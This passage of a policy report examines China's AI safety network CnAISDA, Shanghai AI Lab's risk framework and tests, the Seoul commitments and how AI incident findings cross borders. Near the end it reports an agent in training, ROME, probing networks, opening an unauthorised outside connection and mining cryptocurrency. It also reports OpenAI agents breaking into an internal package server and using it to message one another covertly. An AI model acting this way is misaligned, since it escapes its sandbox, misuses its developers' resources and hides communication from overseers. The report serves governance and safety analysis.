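- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory that both builds and tests models
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped to organise the Paris launch
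- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng Yi works
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which does research for the government and coordinates more than twenty industry bodies.

CCID, like CAICT, comes under MIIT. Singer and colleagues found it the most surprising member because it had done little work on AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development in a group that otherwise leans towards safety.

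The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, ends in the word for "network", which describes the body better than "association" because each member keeps its own leadership and work. Singer and colleagues argue that this structure let the government avoid choosing a winner among institutions with competing claims. The English name may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The names also differ in emphasis, with development placed before safety in the Chinese and after it in the English.

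The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which creates a more practical difficulty. DigiChina points out that Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* is older than the international debate on AI safety and addresses partly different concerns. Two sides could agree to exchange safety findings and then discover that one meant models that deceive their testers and the other meant models that produce forbidden political content.

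CnAISDA's best-known figures were all well connected before it was founded. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it to foreign audiences in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website did not list her. She leads a centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has warned publicly that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and is known for the "45-degree law", the principle that safety should advance in step with capability.

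AI Frontiers also found CAICT's Wei Kai among the leaders listed on the website, so a foreign expert who meets CnAISDA may be talking to someone who helps write Chinese standards.

This membership makes CnAISDA much more like a safety institute than the Forum. The Forum's members build the models they report on, but most of CnAISDA's founders can only study models built by others. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a partial exception because it trains the InternLM models, so it could have incident findings of its own. Tsinghua is also linked to industry through Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which grew out of the university's research. But neither connection entitles CnAISDA to the findings from DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own tests.

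### Staff, budget, testing and legal standing

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no evidence of dedicated staff, a research team or a budget at CnAISDA. By comparison, Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers reached the same conclusion about CnAISDA in October, and added that it still had no Chinese-language website.

By July 2026, CnAISDA was active enough to organise an international meeting in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists four co-hosts, three of them parts of Tsinghua. It names no CnAISDA director, secretariat or employee, and mentions no budget. The simplest explanation is that CnAISDA still borrows people and rooms from its members, though it might have a small office that it does not advertise.

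CnAISDA's stated position on testing has changed more than its practice. In 2025 it did not test models. According to the 2026 account, it will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but the work that speakers presented in Shanghai came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign institute that wanted to compare test results would still need to talk to one of those two institutions.

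At the launch, Fu Ying said only that CnAISDA had government support. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, confirmed that support at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official. It is good evidence that Beijing approves of CnAISDA, but approval does not give CnAISDA legal powers. Neither Huo's reported remarks nor the 2026 description of CnAISDA mentions a law that created it, a ministry that supervises it or any power to impose requirements on companies.

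The government has also worked on AI risk through other bodies. China's official AI safety governance framework came from the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the internet regulator. CnAISDA did not publish the framework, but people from its member institutions could influence it, since many leading Chinese experts and laboratories took part in the drafting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

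### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

Among CnAISDA's members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced the strongest technical work. In July 2025 it released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, which is not a founding member. The framework resembles the safety frameworks of Western companies, but any developer can adopt it.

The framework defines red lines as outcomes that nobody should accept, then identifies the situations that could lead to them. Yellow lines mark early warning signs. An assessor places a model in a green, yellow or red zone by considering the setting in which people use it, who or what might cause harm through it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model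 reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 models. Thirteen were open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab ran 11 kinds of experiment in seven risk areas.

| Risk | What the laboratory examined | Result, July 2025 |
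|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding hidden data on servers; turning a software weakness into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical harm | Fixing faulty laboratory protocols; dangerous knowledge, and whether the model refuses to share it | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
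| Deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to pursue the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without human supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone given |

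No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory found that newly released models were getting gradually worse safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion. It published this trend openly, which is useful to developers in any country. It could test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without an agreement with either company because it could use the versions available to customers.

The laboratory ran its tests with its own OpenCompass software and Inspect, a free testing program from the British safety institute. It used OpenCompass for the standard tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics, and seems to have used Inspect for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. On GAIA, a benchmark of such tasks, DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored 50.3% and OpenAI's o4-mini 61.2%. With common software, testers in London could repeat a Chinese experiment and look for the cause if their scores differed.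 This cooperation is modest, but it matters for incident findings because a recipient who can reproduce a result does not have to rely on the sender's account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's choice of risks and methods as a sign of convergence with British and American testing, according to AI Frontiers.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses more complex hacking scenarios, examines agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests ways of reducing the risks. It covers five areas, leaving out collusion as well as biological and chemical harm, where the laboratory had been least certain of its earlier results.

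In July 2026 the laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the framework. Four months later Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating these models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because a developer cannot recall them or see how people use them. It also advises testers to judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make of it after removing its safeguards. Incident findings about open models are unusually urgent because, if someone discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them prepare.

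### Tests by other members

CAICT's main contribution is its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large models. Wei Liang, CAICT's vice president, presented it at the Paris launch as part of Chinese industry's work on safety. CAICT extended the benchmark in February 2026, bringing its planned coverage closer to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's. The laboratory publishes long technical reports in English with scores for named models, so foreign researchers can use them directly. CAICT often withholds the models' names, but it deals regularly with the companies through the AIIA.

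Singer and colleagues caution that CnAISDA members' evaluations vary widely and that their quality is sometimes hard to judge. Some test whether a model produces content that would damage China's image, while others test whether it helps with dangerous chemicals. A foreign recipient of a Chinese finding would therefore need to see the method as well as the score.

Zeng Yi's group in Beijing takes a broader view of what to test for. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a laboratory at the Institute of Automation. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the tests cover risks ranging from autonomous agents and robots to catastrophic and existential risks. He sees a division of labour in which institutions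 in Shanghai build the testing systems while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This arrangement would suit an exchange of methods well, but an urgent warning would be harder to direct because a foreign sender would have to know which institution handled the subject.

### Whether companies give members unpublished findings

There is no public evidence that companies regularly give confidential findings about dangerous models to any CnAISDA member, though CAICT may receive some in its other roles.

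The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 evaluation did not depend on confidential access. All eight Chinese models in it were open, and the laboratory chose models available before its cut-off date of 10 July. A year later, Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand to see unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. He also notes that the laboratory develops its own models. A company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a competitor, even if the competitor's safety researchers had no commercial motive.

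CAICT is more likely to receive such material, through the AIIA and its vulnerability database, but its complaint in January 2026 about scattered information suggests that it had no steady supply. CnAISDA membership does not oblige CAICT to share what it receives with Tsinghua or a foreign partner.

A case from August 2026 is more encouraging. Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws, and the model became so good at finding and exploiting them that the company postponed releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay, during which selected security partners had early access. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, add that these partners first tested the model in controlled settings. So at least one Chinese developer has let outsiders examine a dangerous ability before the public could use it. Tse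 and colleagues do not name the partners, so a CnAISDA member could have been among them. Even so, Z.ai chose the partners and did not need CnAISDA to arrange their access.

Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers and users of open models share early warnings and respond to incidents together. Z.ai helped write this recommendation, which is a small sign that a leading Chinese developer sees the need for such an exchange.

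Company staff and CnAISDA's experts already work together in other settings. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its contributors came from CAICT, Tsinghua, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and several foreign organisations. They assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They recommended coordinated reporting, so that what one organisation learns can protect others across borders. The people who would need to agree on an exchange can evidently write about it together, but their report relies on public information and did not require any company to reveal a finding.

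### Early warnings and the Shanghai dialogue

CnAISDA's founding document, which it shared at its Paris launch, is more closely connected to incident findings than the association's later activities are. The third of its six proposals for international cooperation is for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and, in the English version, to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks. Such a threshold is a level of danger at which somebody should raise the alarm.

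The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduce beside the English, does not mention a threshold and instead calls for early warning (预警) of such systems. The difference matters for an exchange because a warning has to reach someone, while two countries can agree on a threshold without ever telling each other when a model reaches it. However, neither version specifies a sender or a recipient. The fourth proposal calls for research institutions, companies and governments to share more information about standards, regulation and research, but does not mention incidents.

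CnAISDA's first large event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. CAICT's Yu Xiaohui warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also used the session to release the follow-up text to the AIIA's commitments. A new website listed Honor, Qi An Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE as additional signatories of the original commitments, which brings the total to the 22 that CAICT later counted. Moonshot AI was therefore probably still not a signatory.

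A smaller workshop that week dealt more directly with incidents, covering early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, according to Concordia AI. The hosts included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, and the Tsinghua centres led by Fu Ying and Xue Lan. Participants from industry, research and international organisations met under the Chatham House rule, which lets them repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. CnAISDA was not a host, although Fu and Xue are two of its leading figures.

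On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA held its own closed-door evening dialogue in Shanghai. The more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants came from universities, think tanks, companies and research institutions, and included conference delegates from Britain, India, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened by warning about misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of human thinking. Xue Lan spoke on assessing national AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is.

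The discussion then turned to evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes. The Institute for AI International Governance does not report any discussion of particular incidents or name the companies that attended. Participants may have discussed incidents privately, which would be one reason to hold a closed meeting. But a meeting of 70 people, including embassy officials, was not a suitable setting for a company to describe a working attack on its own model.

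### CnAISDA's standing abroad

China created a counterpart to the safety institutes, but this did not bring it into their international network. In its 2026 account, the Institute for AI International Governance promises more exchanges with foreign safety institutes but does not claim membership in the network or describe a joint test with any of them. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended the Paris events, reports that the Chinese delegation saw the network as a way for the West to set common testing rules without China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would then build a rival system. That would make it harder for developers to judge foreign warnings, because the two sides would measure the same danger differently.

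Foreign institutes can work with individual members without settling this dispute. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute had contacted Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses. BAAI's place on the Entity List makes similar work riskier for American organisations.

Geopolitechs was sceptical of CnAISDA from the start, describing it as a loose network with no executive body, whose main function would be to represent China. AI Frontiers was more positive, calling it an authoritative formal channel, though one that had taken little substantive action. Singer and colleagues think that even a body with no new staff is useful if it gives foreigners a clear place to start. Triolo suggests that "where is China's safety institute?" may have been the wrong question, since China often divides work on strategic technologies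 among overlapping institutions.

Triolo is persuasive about testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does serious work, and doing it in CnAISDA's name would not improve it. The sceptics have the better case on incident findings, because dividing the work among research institutions does not help if none of them regularly hears from the companies. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same 2026 conference as Triolo, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules and give loss of control little priority. A foreign visitor who meets Yao or Zeng could therefore form too hopeful a view of the developers' own priorities.

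Graylin expects proposals on criminal and terrorist use of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks to get further in China than proposals on AI escaping human control. CnAISDA could help with proposals on misuse by finding the right expert at CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory and arranging a meeting. It is less suited to emergencies, because an urgent warning from a foreign laboratory would reach an office at Tsinghua University, which would then have to persuade a company to listen. The two governments have had their own channel for incidents since September 2026.

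## Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed the Seoul safety commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed them too. The commitments cover information sharing more directly than the AIIA's text does, but each company decides what to share and with whom, and no organisation exists to pass findings between signatories.

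### The framework and the promise to stop

The main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses on what this involves.

Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples and monitors how close its models are to crossing them. It also describes what it will do when a model reaches one. In extreme cases, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk back below the threshold.

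The AIIA's commitments contain nothing this strong. Still, under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high would rarely have to stop.

The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Chinese models often fall slightly short of that. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when tested in 2026, but trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. On a strict reading, GLM-5.2 would be exempt. However, Zhipu signed as a frontier developer, so it would look odd for it to argue now that its models did not count.

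### What the signatories promised to share

In the first of two passages on sharing, part of a list of best practices, the companies agreed "to work toward information sharing". The passage does not specify what information they should share, with whom or by when. The Forum's members made this commitment somewhat more concrete ten months later, when they signed their own agreement. The Chinese signatories have not announced anything comparable with each other or with a foreign partner.

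The second passage, in the seventh clause, matters more for incident findings. A signatory must be open about how it carries out the commitments, but it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still give those details to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Many serious findings would fall under this exception. For example, the details of a test showing that a model had crossed a threshold would often be too dangerous to publish.

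Z.ai's home government is China's because the company has its headquarters there, regardless of where its users live or where harm occurs. Suppose Z.ai found that one of its models could break into a widely used American program. Under the clause, Z.ai would be expected to tell the Chinese government or a body it appoints, which could well be CAICT. The US government and the program's maker would learn of the finding only if Z.ai or the Chinese government chose to tell them. Likewise, OpenAI would be expected to tell the US government about its findings, and the clause does not entitle the Chinese government to them.

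The word "including" allows a company to treat a foreign safety institute or another signatory as a trusted actor, so a Chinese developer that wanted to warn Anthropic could present the warning as part of keeping its Seoul commitments. But "as appropriate" also allows it to stay silent, and it would probably consult its own government before deciding.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should seek their home governments' input on thresholds where appropriate, and should align those thresholds with any relevant international agreement their home governments have joined. If China and the United States agreed on red lines for AI, signatories in both countries would already have promised to respect them.

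### Who signed, and who stayed out

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic, according to an updated British government document reported by MLex (2025). The Paris summit opened three days later, so the new signatories had almost no time to meet the deadline for publishing a framework.

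The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. According to Singer, they approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit because they knew the commitments would be of limited use without them. He does not name these companies or say why they declined, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Singer's explanation is that ideas about governance last longer in China when people can trace them to Chinese roots. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and he expected companies to likewise commit to a domestic text before the international one. He also suggests that the AIIA's text has no red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have seemed too restrictive. The same concern may have discouraged companies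 from signing the Seoul text, in which red lines are central.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, offers a more general reason. Chinese companies may see less need for voluntary promises because they deal with their government through existing and draft regulations and standards.

MiniMax and 01.AI behaved as Singer expected, endorsing the AIIA's commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later. DeepSeek and Alibaba also signed the AIIA's commitments, but the index still listed neither as a Seoul signatory in July 2026. The domestic commitments may have made it easier for some companies to sign the international ones, while others may have felt that one set was enough.

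### The two texts compared

All three Seoul signatories also signed the AIIA's text, so they have made both sets of promises.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets levels of intolerable risk, explains them and gives examples | Each company sets its own risk baselines |
| Halting | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below its thresholds | No such promise |
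| External testing | Internal and external red-teaming; companies consider outside evaluations where appropriate | Specialists red-team a model before its release or update |
| Disclosure | A safety framework, progress in applying it, and each model's abilities and limits | Safety measures, each model's abilities and limits, and warnings of potential risks |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" it; give sensitive details to trusted actors, including home governments | Report flaws in infrastructure, to no named recipient; share research with the public |

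The Seoul text is the better basis for exchanging incident findings because a threshold makes it clear when a company has something to report, and the seventh clause names at least one recipient. But Singer found the AIIA's text more thorough on protecting data and infrastructure. It also includes a promise about open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not mention even though many Chinese developers release their models openly.

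Under the AIIA's text, CAICT was also to collect disclosures from the signatories. No government collected disclosures for the Seoul commitments, so the evidence on compliance comes from outside groups.

### Three missing frameworks

Zhipu appeared for a while to have complied. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the company said it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. The institute repeated this claim in an assessment in late 2025.

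METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists companies' published safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, the list named Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the Seoul signatories that had not yet published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that December, none of them Chinese.

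METR was almost certainly right. It points readers to the documents it counts, while the Future of Life Institute relied on the company's word and acknowledges that it cannot verify such answers. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said that it had no official framework yet. The year before, it may have been thinking of an internal document or may have read the question loosely. A company's answer to a questionnaire, whether the company is Chinese or American, is weak evidence when nobody can inspect what it describes.

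Less evidence is available on the other two companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute does not grade them, so METR's list is the most recent check on them, and either company may have published something since it was compiled.

Z.ai came closer to meeting the Seoul commitments in November 2026, when it published a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. But the framework recommends practices to developers in general, and Z.ai still has to say which thresholds it applies to its own models.

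### How the index grades Chinese developers

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. One of the experts, Zeng Yi, leads much of the safety testing in Beijing. The table shows the three Chinese companies, with Anthropic and the French developer Mistral for comparison.

| Company | Signed Seoul | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing |
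|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | D- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but has the same July grades in the table as Alibaba, which did not sign. The reviewers gave a little credit for signing safety commitments, but one of them dismissed such promises as generic. They found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers but criticised its "complete passivity" in relying on government guidance to manage the most extreme risks.

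The grades depend heavily on public documents, which puts companies that explain themselves mainly to regulators at a disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by briefing the reviewers on Chinese law. The low grades also do not mean that Z.ai's leaders are indifferent to safety. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No corporate leader at any other company in the index had signed it.

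### What Z.ai says it would report

Z.ai's survey answers are the most specific public account of what a Chinese developer would do with an incident finding. In both 2025 and 2026, Z.ai said it had a written policy to promptly notify a regulator if testing showed a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. OpenAI said in both years that it had no such policy.

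But Z.ai has not published the limit, so nobody outside the company, except perhaps its regulator, can tell which results would trigger a notification or whether any have. The policy also does not include a public statement, a survey option that Z.ai did not choose.

The company described a fairly complete emergency plan. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and quickly restrict particular abilities, and that it had tested both. It also reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and contacts at government agencies with a 24-hour communication protocol for specific risks such as biology or hacking. In 2026 it added that it had held a full live drill within the past year. These are the company's own claims, but the reviewers gave it some credit for its incident response.

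Z.ai also seems to produce the kind of findings an exchange would need. In 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute that before releasing its flagship model, it had trained versions of the model to excel at dangerous tasks and tested them in biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics. This method shows how dangerous a determined attacker could make a model. OpenAI and xAI said they had not used it for their flagship models that year.

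The survey answers do not mention sharing findings with other developers. For American members of the Forum, the index cites the Forum's agreement as a way to share findings within the industry. For the Chinese companies, it cites only regulations that require them to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, and it notes that these regulations do not directly address catastrophic risks.

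### GLM-5.3

The clearest example of Z.ai handling a dangerous ability is its delayed release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

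Z.ai held the weights back while it worked on safeguards, which is much of what a safety framework would call for. But the model card does not mention a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have made Z.ai wait longer or keep the weights private. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai cannot add such a requirement now that the weights are public, and the model card shows more than 400,000 downloads in a month.

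Z.ai did share some security findings openly. It launched a website about the more than 2,400 flaws it says its models have found, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software, Axios reported. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. So a Chinese developer can share useful security findings about Western software, at least when the flaws are in someone else's product.

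Other findings about GLM-5.3 came from outsiders in September. CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of its safeguards. The testers did not need the Seoul commitments, since anyone can download the model. Western governments had already tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the same way. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Open weights make information exchange less necessary for measuring what a released model can do, but they do not reveal what Z.ai saw during training, what its security partners told it or what its unreleased models can do.

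Some companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments have also taken safety measures. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive hacking in Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. A foreign body seeking Chinese partners should therefore look beyond the Seoul signatories.

### Western signatories that did not publish

By METR's count, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a full framework by late 2025, and five of those were from outside China. Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Chinese record was still worse, since none of the three Chinese signatories had published a full framework, compared with 12 of the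 17 others.

Mistral is the closest comparison with Z.ai. Both develop capable models, both signed in May 2024, and the 2026 index found no published framework from either. But Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on their severity. So a company without a published framework may still report to a regulator, as Z.ai says it would.

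Companies may weaken a framework even after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might carry on. This is not necessarily a breach of the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. But it weakens the promise to halt, and a Chinese developer could reasonably ask why it should make a promise that its rivals are abandoning. Outsiders noticed the American companies' changes only because those companies had published their earlier promises, and they would not know if Z.ai relaxed its internal limits.

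### Whether signatories could exchange findings

The British government publishes the list of signatories to the Seoul commitments, but nobody really administers them. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one update, the additions of 7 February 2025. The text does not provide for a secretariat, a complaints procedure or a penalty. METR and the Future of Life Institute track compliance on their own initiative, but both work with published material, so a company could not use either as a channel for confidential findings.

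The nearest thing to regular international reporting is a separate scheme that the G7 countries created and the OECD runs. Companies answer questions about their safety practices, including how they manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so the scheme would not suit confidential findings. The 2026 index found no submissions from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek and noted that none of the three is based in a G7 country.

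Two signatories could still deal with each other directly. Z.ai and Anthropic, for example, have both promised to work toward information sharing, and either could cite that promise if its government or board asked why it was talking to a rival. They would need to agree on their own confidentiality terms.

They would also need a shared way to describe how dangerous a model is. If Anthropic warned that a model had crossed one of Anthropic's published thresholds, Z.ai could look up what that meant. A similar warning from Z.ai would be much harder to interpret until Z.ai publishes the safety framework it promised in 2024.

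## How two real incidents became known across the border

Companies sometimes publish findings about AI incidents, so this information already passes between China and the United States without any agreement. Two cases show how well this works. In one, while teams affiliated with Alibaba were training an AI agent called ROME, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

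### ROME

The main source on ROME is *Let It Flow*, a technical report that the developers published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. Most of it explains how to train agents that write software. The developers trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. ROME worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept its actions from affecting anything outside.

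The first warning came early one morning, when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The traffic included probes of the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intrusion.

But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the model's logs that it had started the actions itself.

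Nobody had asked ROME to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The researchers were most struck by the outside connection, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's controls on incoming traffic. They described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning but did not report an experiment to confirm that.

They addressed the problem with more training data. They searched the logs for similar behaviour, built tasks with hidden security traps, and paired the tasks with examples of how to complete them safely. They also called for "sustained community attention" to the problem.

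The Western press took more than two months to notice the incident. Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March 2026, The Block published *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) on 8 March, and Semafor published *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) on 9 March. The delay is understandable, because the paper's abstract does not mention the incident and the account comes about fifteen pages in, under a heading about the composition of safety data.

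Some of the coverage was unreliable. Semafor wrote that ROME "was stopped", but the researchers described repeated violations and later retraining, not a shutdown. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the press. Its automatically generated entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), summarises the case correctly but cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot as the reason for classifying it as an incident. The software probably picked that up from the Axios article, which mentioned such a lawsuit in passing. A developer relying on the monitor would have learned that something had happened but would have needed the original report to understand it.

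### What the ROME report left out

Another developer could learn from the report that agents in training may attack their surroundings and that firewall records can expose them, but would need more detail to check its own agents properly. The researchers gave no dates for the alerts, no count of the episodes that went wrong and no logs. They did not describe the tasks or rewards involved, or explain how the traffic got out of the sandbox.

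The researchers also did not say who controlled the outside computer, which matters because an agent that had obtained its own server would be far more alarming than one that had copied an address from a web page. Without the logs, outsiders cannot rule out that the agent was following malicious instructions hidden in something it downloaded. They also did not report alongside the incident how often the behaviour came back after the new training, so a developer that copied their remedy would not know how well it worked.

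Press coverage did not supply the missing information. Axios asked the researchers and Alibaba for comment, and neither responded immediately. No later statement by Alibaba is known.

The AIIA, CnAISDA and the Chinese authorities are not known to have played any part. Alibaba owned the servers and the firewall, so it could investigate without outside help. It may have told a regulator privately. Publishing the incident was consistent with the promise to share research with the public that Alibaba made when it signed the AIIA's 2024 commitments. But the AIIA does not seem to have used the finding, even in its 2026 guide to the safe use of agents.

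### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The American incident began inside OpenAI's network. In a 37-page technical report published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the first serious signs to May. An agent in training could not complete a task because it needed files from the internet and had no access. It tried to break into Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied the agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent discovered that it could leave files there. Within days, other agents were using such files to leave one another messages.

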